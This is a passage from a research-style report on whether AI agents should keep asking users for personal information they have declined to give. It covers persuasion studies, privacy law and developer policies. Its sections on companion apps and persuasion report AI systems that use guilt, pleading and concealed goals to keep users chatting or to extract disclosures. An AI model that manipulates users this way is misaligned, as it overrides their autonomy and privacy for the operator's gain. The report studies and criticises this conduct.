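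To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.32 percentage points, with the smaller model's effect rising from about 6 points to 9. For commercial models, the increase was only 0.63 points. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

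Personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version of it added more than 1. The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. A model told to fabricate information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

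Newer models still persuade mainly by writing more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI wrote 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

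This explanation doesn't carry over well to disclosure. The unrestricted AI made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation, but a person who won't state their income is unlikely to be holding back for lack of facts. An agent may be able to usefully add only one true reason, and in the questionnaire experiment by Themistocleous and colleagues, giving reasons made only a small difference.

The weak effect of personalisation on persuasion may not carry over to disclosure either. Knowing a voter's age does little to make an argument about housing policy more persuasive, but an agent that knows a user has just separated from their partner can ask the question that gets them talking.

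### From opinions to actions

In the persuasion experiment closest to disclosure, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) instructed models to get British adults to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. Signing required a name, an email address and agreement to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign after these conversations than after conversations on a neutral subject, and 19.7 points more likely in a second study with other strategies.

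Nobody could sign without giving contact details, so the conversations did increase disclosure. But the results don't separate willingness to support the cause from willingness to hand over an email address. The researchers also didn't store what people entered, so they couldn't later check whether the names were real.

Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. "Commitment escalation", in which the model led people from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge, increased signing by 20.6 points. Combining all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points.

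Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, and warn that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it is based on only eight strategies. The measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The conversations also changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. If disclosure works like signing, which no one has tested, encouragement would mainly affect users who don't much mind answering, and users who firmly refuse would be hard to persuade.

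The 2026 contest between AI and human experts also tested whether they could persuade people to act. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation study, people received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. But the charity still had the first donation. Disclosure is more like that donation than like an opinion, so the fading of persuasion does little to help someone who has already answered.

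### When the user says goodbye

None of these experiments tested what a model should do when someone wants to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps can avoid such replies.

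To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
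| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did, though those who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every group but not the extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to object. About three-quarters of the replies that the researchers read repeated that the person was leaving, many of them politely. An operator that counted these messages as engagement would be including people who were trying to leave.

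Of these tactics, complaining about not getting an answer is the closest to asking again. It prompted more messages but also made people more inclined to quit. The hint worked best and didn't measurably increase people's intention to quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues tested the hint again after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes and found no difference, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long acquaintance.

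The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than real users are. They also gave up only a minute or so of their time. A person might stay that long to hear "one more thing" and still refuse to disclose their income.

### Small requests first

An agent can also ask for something easy before it asks for what it wants. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and one explanation for why it works is that people who have agreed once want to behave consistently.

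Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique on sign-up forms for a financial technology company and a university alumni group. People disclosed more when the questions went from less to more intrusive and when the form spread them over several pages. Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, found in a laboratory study and again online that people disclosed more personal data if they had answered an earlier request for it. In the online study, their privacy concern did not change.

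Both studies concern people who had agreed to something, so they can't justify asking again after someone has declined a question. They do suggest that users can end up disclosing more without deciding that privacy matters less to them. This happens more easily in a conversation than on a form, because people can often see how long a form is in advance but don't know how many questions a chatbot will ask.

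### Pressing people to pay

Debt collectors do go back to people who have not complied. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied AI debt collectors that called borrowers for a Chinese consumer lender. They describe debt collection as persuading people to do something costly, and give honestly reporting an accident to an insurer as another example of a costly act.

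The lender randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first four days of calls and others to human callers throughout. After four days, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, by 12% of the overdue debt. Human callers then took over and closed most of the gap, but a difference of nearly 1% remained a year later. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

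Human callers phoned more often, so the researchers also compared only the first call that each borrower answered. In that comparison, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one. Borrowers can promise to pay just to get off the phone, much as users can invent an income to end a chatbot's questions.

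The data come from 2021 to 2023, and these callers were much cruder than current models. They sorted each reply into one of seven categories, answered from scripts and had obviously synthetic voices. A current voice agent might well do better. The lasting damage is a more useful warning, because it shows that the way an operator asks now can reduce cooperation later, and that an operator who measured only the first few days would miss the loss.

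More contact isn't always more effective. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, a field experiment in the Netherlands, found that borrowers repaid more, with fewer calls, when an algorithm rather than human officers decided whom to call. But users aren't obliged to tell an insurance adviser their income the way borrowers are obliged to repay a lender, so even strong evidence that repeated calls recover debts would not show that repeated questions are acceptable.

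### Which findings carry over

The petition results make it likely that a brief conversation can get some people to give contact details they would otherwise have withheld. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to information about income or health, where people have more to lose. Paid participants may also be more patient than ordinary users.

Pleasant or intriguing approaches got people to stay longer after saying goodbye and to share more personal data with the data-seeking chatbots. In both cases, they did so without provoking the objections that blunt pressure did. This seems the most transferable finding because it held for both outcomes.

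Being recognisably artificial may help or hinder an agent, depending on its goal. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by saying that they were AI. In health interviews, people who believed that a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of being judged. A user may therefore buy less from a machine than from a person but confide more in it. Persuasion experiments that hide whether the speaker is a person or a machine can't settle this.

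### An experiment on asking again

A direct test would randomise people when they refuse. Participants would use an AI adviser for something they wanted, such as checking whether they qualify for help with their energy bills, and it would ask all of them for their income in the same words. The software would randomly assign each person who declined a maximum of zero, one, two or three re-asks. For those with at least one, it would also randomly select whether the adviser repeats the question neutrally, gives a true reason or appeals to emotion. This makes ten groups of similarly reluctant people, including one whose refusal the adviser accepts.

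Researchers would need to know participants' true incomes to detect false answers. Participants could agree at sign-up to a check against payroll records, but people who agree are probably less private than most. A second version could use facts that a survey panel already holds. Researchers should also tell participants beforehand that the adviser may repeat questions, even if the warning makes some of them refuse more readily, and let them leave with full pay.

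The main result should be the share of everyone in each group who gives a true answer, a false answer or no answer. Comparing only those who answer would be misleading, because an emotional appeal may persuade different people than a reason does. Suppose 1,000 people refuse to answer, one true reason then yields 190 true answers and 10 false ones, and two further appeals add 40 true and 60 false. Those appeals would increase the number of answers, but most of the added ones would be false.

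Two weeks later, the researchers would measure regret by letting people review and delete their answers. They should also tell people who never answered what help they might have missed, and ask whether they wish the adviser had tried again. Otherwise the study would miss any regret about not answering.

With about 290 people per group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who answer after first refusing, at the usual 5% significance level. Ten groups would require 2,900 people who refuse, or 29,000 participants if one in ten declined to state their income. That is fewer than half as many as took part in the 2025 persuasion experiments. False answers and regret would be rarer, so detecting differences in them would require larger groups. A first study might therefore compare only three policies: accepting the refusal, giving one true reason, and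 making three emotional appeals.

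## What limits do laws and developers' rules already set?

Laws and company policies already restrict agents that collect personal information. Most govern why an organisation wants the information, whether people agreed to give it, or whether anyone deceived them. Few cover what an agent may do after someone declines to answer, and most numerical limits apply to something other than the number of questions in a conversation.

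### Necessary data and free consent

The European Union's main privacy law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It doesn't protect an American applying through HealthCare.gov, so suppose a similar insurance agent serves customers in the Netherlands, where people on lower incomes can also get help with their premiums.

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data its purpose requires. The agent needs the user's income to estimate a subsidy but not to compare prices and cover, so a refusal can change what the agent may ask for. If the user declines to give their income and asks to see plans at full price, the agent no longer needs the figure, and further requests for it are hard to justify.

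If an organisation relies on consent, people must give it freely. Article 7(4) of the GDPR, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires anyone judging whether consent is free to give particular weight to whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that also asks customers about their sexual orientation or political beliefs. Customers may think they have to answer to get the films, so the Commission calls this "tied consent" and doesn't consider it free. An insurance agent does much the same if it won't show any plans until users give their income, but not if it only declines to calculate a subsidy.

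But an operator may not need consent. The GDPR also allows organisations to process data they need for a contract, or for steps a person requests before entering one. An insurer could rely on this when a customer has asked for a subsidy estimate. Article 7 would then not apply, though the insurer would still have to minimise the data it collects and treat the customer fairly.

An operator that relies on consent must be able to prove it. A transcript in which the user gives their income only after refusing three times would be poor proof. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, so a user who can give their income in one message should be able to withdraw consent about as quickly.

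The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people, when collecting data from them, what the data is for and what may happen if they don't provide it. A compliant agent would therefore mention the subsidy when it first asks about income. Explaining the reason after a refusal is useful mainly if the agent didn't give it earlier or the user missed it.

### European regulators on repeated requests

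The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, comes closest to addressing repeated requests. The final version of its *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* includes "continuous prompting", one of a group of patterns that overload people with requests or options so that they share more data. *The EDPB sheds light on 'dark patterns' in the new Guidelines 3/2022*, a summary by the law firm Timelex, describes continuous prompting as asking repeatedly "regardless of the choice already communicated by the user".

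According to another summary, published on Mondaq, questioning a person's refusal can mean that they no longer consent freely, because they may simply give in. It can also make the process unfair by prolonging sign-up for people who decline. The second objection applies even if the person never gives in.

One of the EDPB's examples is a social network that keeps asking for a phone number, supposedly for security, although the user has chosen to be contacted by email. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, explains that such requests may breach data minimisation because they ignore alternatives the user already has. The example suggests that regulators would look at a chatbot's requests as well as the user's answers, although an operator could argue that an unanswered question collects no data and so can't breach the GDPR.

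The EDPB also describes "emotional steering", or influencing people's choices by appealing to their emotions. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that motivational wording may count if a company uses it instead of neutral, clear language to support its requests. "I'd hate for your family to miss out" would probably count, while "Income decides whether you get a subsidy" probably wouldn't. Repeating the line about income after every refusal could still be continuous prompting.

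The EDPB wrote these guidelines for social media, and they interpret the GDPR rather than add to it. Applying them to an insurance chatbot is reasonable because the same principles cover both. But the EDPB doesn't say how many requests make prompting continuous, or whether an agent that explains the subsidy once and asks again is informing the user or questioning their refusal.

### When manipulation becomes illegal

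The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (Article 5(1)(a), as quoted by Inside Privacy). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the prohibitions.

An agent that manipulates its users doesn't automatically break this law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban into elements, all of which must be present:

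1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
3. They appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else.

Suppose the insurance agent falsely says it can't find a plan without an income figure, and the user gives one only because they believe this. The first three elements are arguably present. The fourth is doubtful, because if the figure is accurate and the insurer uses it only to estimate a subsidy, it may save the user money. The case would be stronger if the insurer passed the figure to someone who used it against the user, or if pressure led the user to guess low and they later had to repay a large subsidy.

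DLA Piper notes that the ban applies even if no human intended to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers broadened the original proposal to cover unintended harmful effects and effects on groups. This matters for agents that learn to press users through training, without an instruction that an investigator could find. It is less clear whether many small losses of privacy could add up to significant harm to a group.

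Companion chatbots may ask more personal questions than an insurer does. Even so, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the Commission's guidelines list companions designed to be more engaging among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. A companion that asks about a user's day could fit this description, but one that pleads with users not to leave, as several did in tests by De Freitas and colleagues, would be less likely to.

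A neighbouring provision bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could apply when someone urgently needs cheap insurance, but it has the same threshold of significant harm.

### American rules on asking again

The Affordable Care Act, the law behind HealthCare.gov, has its own form of data minimisation. Applicants only have to provide the information "strictly necessary" to confirm their identity, decide whether they are eligible and calculate the help they get. This limits what the application may require, but it doesn't cover how a private company's chatbot should respond when someone browsing plans declines to state their income.

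Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, a business must wait at least 12 months before asking a consumer who has opted out of the sale or sharing of their personal information to allow it again. This waiting period doesn't apply to requests for the information itself. If a user opted out and declined to state their income in the same chat, a business subject to the law would have to wait at least a year before asking again for permission to sell or share their information, but the waiting period wouldn't stop it from asking about their income again a minute later.

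The Act also bars businesses from relying on agreement they obtained through a "dark pattern", which it defines as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the accompanying regulations, the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. In a chat, that would mean a user who can agree in one message should be able to decline in one. The regulations cover privacy requests and consent under the Act, but not every personal question a chatbot asks.

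California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires operators to make clear that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't limit how often a companion may ask about a user's private life. It also excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the insurance agent.

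Debt collection has a clearer numerical limit. Under Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021, federal regulators presume that a collector is harassing someone if it calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of a phone conversation about that debt. Either side can rebut the presumption, so seven calls are a strong guide rather than an absolute limit. The underlying law also requires collectors to stop contacting anyone who tells them to in writing, with a few exceptions, such as notice of a specific legal step.

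The cap is easy to check because phone records show each call. But a collector who reaches someone on the first call can ask for payment many times during that call, and that counts as only one call under the cap. Other rules against harassment apply to what the collector says, but applying them, like applying the EDPB's guidelines, takes judgement. The right to stop all contact is a better model for respecting refusals, but a user who withholds one fact usually wants to continue the rest of the conversation.

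### Refusals under Chinese law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids organisations from refusing someone a product or service because they don't consent to the processing of their personal information, unless the processing is necessary to provide it. This rule resembles the GDPR's rule on tied consent but is more direct.

In 2019, Chinese regulators issued guidance for identifying illegal data collection by apps. Under it, they can treat an app as collecting data without consent if a user has clearly declined and the app frequently asks again in a way that disrupts normal use. Few other rules cover what happens after a refusal, but the guidance doesn't specify how many requests count as "frequently." The regulators had app permissions in mind, such as access to contacts or location, and a question in a chat is easier to disguise than a permission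 request.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules that would have barred human-like AI services from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions and from coaxing out confidential or sensitive information. This draft addresses elicitation more directly than the American and European laws do, though it's unclear whether an ordinary household's income would count as confidential.

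### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of language models also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, whose latest version came out on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the Spec around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. He notes that they often conflict. In the insurance example, faithfulness to the operator's request for an income figure conflicts with the user's freedom to withhold it.

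OpenAI's chain of command puts its own instructions first, then the operator's and then the user's. Mowshowitz found this order essentially unchanged, but with more emphasis at the top on not "exposing private personal information", which is different from asking for it. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example in which a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. Such a rule protects people after they have disclosed something, but doesn't limit how the model gets them to disclose it.

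Where OpenAI discusses questions, it mostly encourages them. According to Cornelißen, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action could have serious consequences. One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. Few people would object to that question, and Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who declines to state their income would be a better test, because both stopping and asking again can have drawbacks.

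Some of the general principles still help when a user refuses to share information. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. If a prompt says to collect a user's income before recommending an insurance plan, an agent that follows it literally will recommend nothing to a user who withholds that figure. But the operator presumably wants to sell insurance, so it might well prefer the agent to continue without it.

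OpenAI also lets a model point out consequences a person may have overlooked, but not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For the insurance agent, this favours mentioning the subsidy once. If the user still declines, a prediction that they will be grateful later doesn't justify asking again. OpenAI's passage is about requests that people might regret, so applying it to refusals is an inference.

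Mowshowitz also notes that models must not get around a prohibition indirectly. If an operator forbids repeat questions about income, a model would break this rule by asking "Would you say you're comfortable financially?" to estimate the same figure. The rule doesn't restrict repeat questions unless someone has already prohibited them.

Cornelißen describes another principle that could work against users. A model shouldn't store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This makes sense when someone wants a short answer on a busy day. But if a developer applied the principle to refusals, the agent could treat "I'd rather not say" as valid for one conversation only and ask again in the next. California, by contrast, makes businesses wait a year after a refusal before asking again for permission to sell a person's data.

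An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) committed the company to safeguarding people's privacy and not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the "red line principles" are unchanged. However, they address large-scale misuse and offer little guidance on a single pushy question. Cornelißen adds that OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

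### What operators may not make Claude do

Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). It allows operators to limit or adjust how Claude helps users, but not to turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harmful the instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator.

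Claude would normally follow an operator's instruction to ask about income before recommending insurance, because the business reason is obvious. But some protections for users apply by default whatever the operator's instructions. Claude should never manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. It should never help with clearly illegal acts against them, including unauthorised data collection. It should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can go elsewhere.

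These protections clearly rule out telling the user that the agent can't find a plan without an income figure, since that is false and the user would object to it. The appeal to the user's family is harder to judge. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues allow Claude to appeal to emotions when the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and a family that doesn't apply for a subsidy may miss out. Much depends, though, on whether the agent is informing the user or exploiting their guilt. European regulators might call the same appeal emotional steering.

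Askell and colleagues list asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that would make Claude more annoying and less useful. This warning concerns unnecessary questions, but a question can be necessary for a task even when the user has already refused to answer it. The constitution's more relevant principle is that users have a right to make decisions within their own lives, which surely includes deciding whether to reveal what they earn.

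The lack of a number is in one sense deliberate, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argue that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. For instance, a strict ban on re-asks would stop an agent from clearing up a misunderstanding and asking again when a user refused because they thought the figure would go to their employer. Askell and colleagues write that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment invites manipulation. An operator that profits from every extra answer has a reason to test how hard a model will push users.

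Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Users who reply "I'd rather not say" would include people who don't know about the subsidy, people who know and don't want it, and people who are afraid of someone seeing the figure. One true explanation helps the first group and does the others little harm. By the third request, most of those still refusing have presumably heard the reason and rejected it. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, though, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

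### What the numbers count

Meta has set one of the few numerical limits on how often a chatbot may contact someone. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was testing chatbots that could message users first. A bot could message first only if the user had started a conversation and sent it at least five messages, and only within 14 days. The bot had to stop if the user didn't answer the first follow-up, which makes this limit stricter than the debt collectors' cap. However, the limit applies only when the user has left the chat.

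| Rule | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Wait at least 12 months | Time between an opt-out and a new request to sell or share the person's data |
| California's companion chatbot law | A reminder at least every 3 hours | Time that a known minor continues to use the chatbot |
| Regulation F | 7 calls in 7 days, then a 7-day wait after a conversation | Calls about one debt, including unanswered ones |
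| Meta's follow-up policy (2025) | 1 unanswered message, within 14 days | Messages that the bot sends after the user has left |

An insurance chatbot could ask for a user's income ten times in one afternoon without exceeding any of these limits. To object, a regulator would need the transcript and would have to show that the requests were unnecessary, unfair or manipulative. AWS's "maxRetries" setting comes closer to limiting repeated requests, but it is a setting each developer configures, not a rule. It also counts attempts to get a usable response without distinguishing a user who refused from one who mistyped their postcode.

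## Where should the limit on persistence lie?

Few rules limit how often an agent may ask for a fact that a user has withheld, so developers who want a limit have to choose their own. The agent could stop at the first refusal, keep asking as long as the benefit of the answer outweighs the downsides of asking, follow the norms of the setting, or press harder when someone's safety is at stake. Each policy has defenders, though most of them were not discussing chatbots.

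### Stopping at the first refusal

The case for stopping at once is that people are entitled to decide who knows what about them. If an agent keeps asking, the user may eventually answer only because they are tired of refusing. Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces, describes nagging as a burden that builds until giving in seems easier than resisting, even when it is against the user's interests.

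Clausen (2020), in *"Next Time" Means "No"*, defends a version of this view for sexual consent. She discusses a widely reported case in which a woman said she had repeatedly declined a man's advances before going along with them. Some commentators argued that the man's power over the woman made the encounter coercive. Clausen thinks it was nonconsensual simply because the woman refused and the man didn't heed her refusal.

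A question about income is a far smaller matter, and asking again isn't what the user declined. But part of the argument still applies. A user who has already said no shouldn't have to show that later requests were coercive.

The main objection is that people sometimes refuse by mistake. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) criticises the assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree to hand over data. People may also lack relevant facts when they refuse, for instance if they have never heard of the subsidy.

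An agent can correct a mistaken refusal without asking again. It could say, "That's fine. Income decides whether you get a subsidy, so you can add it later if you want me to check." Such a refusal is also usually easier to repair than a mistaken disclosure, because the user can supply their income any time before enrolment closes.

Still, if an agent stops at the first refusal, some people who would have answered truthfully when asked again will never return to the subject. They lose something as a result, and where the limit should lie depends partly on how much they lose.

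### Asking while the answer is worth it

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, developed a procedure that language models can use to weigh a question's benefit against its cost. Before asking, the model estimates how good its best action would be on average once it had the answer, V(after), and how good its best action would be now, V(now). It then calculates

*net value = V(after) − V(now) − c*

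where c is the cost of asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive one. An answer that wouldn't change the model's advice is worth nothing, so the procedure already rules out asking from mere curiosity.

Dong and colleagues tested this procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But c covers only the user's time and effort. A question about income takes no longer to answer than one about a postcode, so the formula would treat them as equally burdensome. The procedure also assumes the user will choose from a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't allow for "I'd rather not say".

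Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, include privacy in the calculation. They studied web searches, where personal facts can help a search engine guess which page someone wants. Their score for a set of facts A is

*F(A) = U(A) − λC(A)*

Here U is how much the facts improve the service, C is the privacy loss from sharing them, and λ converts one into the other. C depends on how sensitive each fact is and how easily the facts together identify the person.

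Krause and Horvitz expect each additional fact about a user to improve the service less and reduce privacy more than the one before. Learning someone's gender does little to identify them among a billion people, but it identifies them if the only candidates are one man and one woman. An adviser that already knows a user's postcode, age and household size therefore needs a better reason to ask for another fact than an adviser that knows nothing about the user.

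### What a second request might be worth

The insurance adviser shows how the sums could work out. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose the adviser picks the right plan for 60% of users when it doesn't know their income, 90% when it has the true figure and 40% when it has a false one. A wrong plan costs the user $500. A truthful answer then saves the user $150 on average (0.3 × $500), while a false one costs them $100 (0.2 × $500).

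Now suppose that half of the people who decline would answer if the adviser asked again, and that 40% of their answers would be false. The average value of the re-ask is

*0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2) × $500 = $25*

An operator that assumed every request produces a truthful answer would overestimate this sixfold.

Out of 100 people who decline, if asked again, 30 would give a true figure and gain $150 each, 20 would give a false one and lose $100 each, and 50 would refuse again. But all 100 have to put up with the second request. If each of them dislikes it as much as losing $30, asking again does more harm than good.

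Lost trust can have the same effect. Suppose that some of those who refuse again leave in annoyance, and that people choosing alone find the right plan only 30% of the time. Each person who leaves then loses $150. If 17 of the original 100 leave, the total loss slightly exceeds the total gain from asking.

The result also depends on how many answers are false. If 60% are false, asking again has no value even if nobody minds it. Each further request would go to people who had already held out longer, so it would probably get fewer answers, and a larger share of them might be false.

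Instead of asking for the exact figure again, the adviser could offer broad income bands, which reveal less. Or it could continue without the answer and show both the best plan with a subsidy and the best plan without one. Users could then choose between them based on what they know about their own income. The table gives the average gain per person who declined, compared with recommending a single plan without knowing their income.

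| What the adviser does next | Assumptions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again for the exact figure | Half answer, 40% of them falsely | $25 |
| Offers income bands | 60% answer, 20% of them falsely; the adviser is right 80% of the time with a true band and 40% with a false one | $36 |
| Shows both plans and asks nothing | The user ends up with the right plan 75% of the time | $75 |
| Shows both plans, then asks for the exact figure | Half answer, 40% of them falsely, and the adviser relies on what they say | $62.50 |

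In the last row, asking again reduces the gain by $12.50 because the adviser already does well without the answer, so false figures do more harm than true ones can offset. At these rates of answering and lying, asking again does harm whenever the adviser can get more than 70% of users into the right plan without knowing their income. Improving the advice for people who decline may therefore be a better use of effort than trying to persuade them.

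Offering bands after a refusal still means asking again, even though it looks good in the table. The adviser can avoid this by including the bands in its original question.

The cost-benefit view is weak because it depends on someone's estimates of the benefit and the discomfort. An operator that earns money from complete profiles has a reason to overestimate the benefit to users and underestimate their discomfort. The agent doesn't know how much a particular user minds, either, and the refusal is probably the best evidence it will get. If the agent raised its estimate of c after a refusal, that might settle whether it should ask again, without any separate appeal to rights.

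Even if the numbers are accurate, the $25 average doesn't settle whether it is right to help 30 people while leaving 20 worse off. Those 20 said something false to end a conversation they had already tried to end. Krause and Horvitz also describe an approach that provides the best possible service while keeping the privacy cost below a fixed cap. A fixed limit on re-asks works similarly, because it applies however large the estimated benefits are.

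### Following the norms of the setting

People don't object to every request for personal facts. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that we don't ask co-workers what they earn, but that building owners expect tenants to provide details of their finances. According to her theory, contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in line with the legitimate norms of a social setting, such as healthcare or education. Each norm has five parts:

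- whom the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- the conditions under which it passes from one to the other, which she calls the transmission principle.

When an applicant tells an insurance adviser their income so that it can check for a subsidy, all five parts may be appropriate. If the adviser then passes the figure to an advertiser, people may reasonably object because the recipient has changed, even though the information is the same. Nissenbaum lists consent, notice and coercion among the possible transmission principles, so it also matters whether the user offered the figure freely or gave it only after a fourth request. These distinctions help explain why it may be acceptable for a doctor to ask twice about drinking but not for a shopping assistant to ask even once.

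However, customers may expect a salesperson to be pushy, and that doesn't make it right for an insurance bot to be. Nissenbaum also judges established norms themselves, by the interests of those affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, she argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, an insurance bot that presses people until they invent an income defeats the purpose of asking.

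Nobody has settled which norms apply to a new kind of agent. An insurance chatbot resembles a broker, a government form and, if it is warm enough, a friend. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that judges who applied contextual integrity would tend to favour companies, because the theory's complexity helps whichever side has more money and courtroom experience. He doesn't claim that other theories of privacy would do better.

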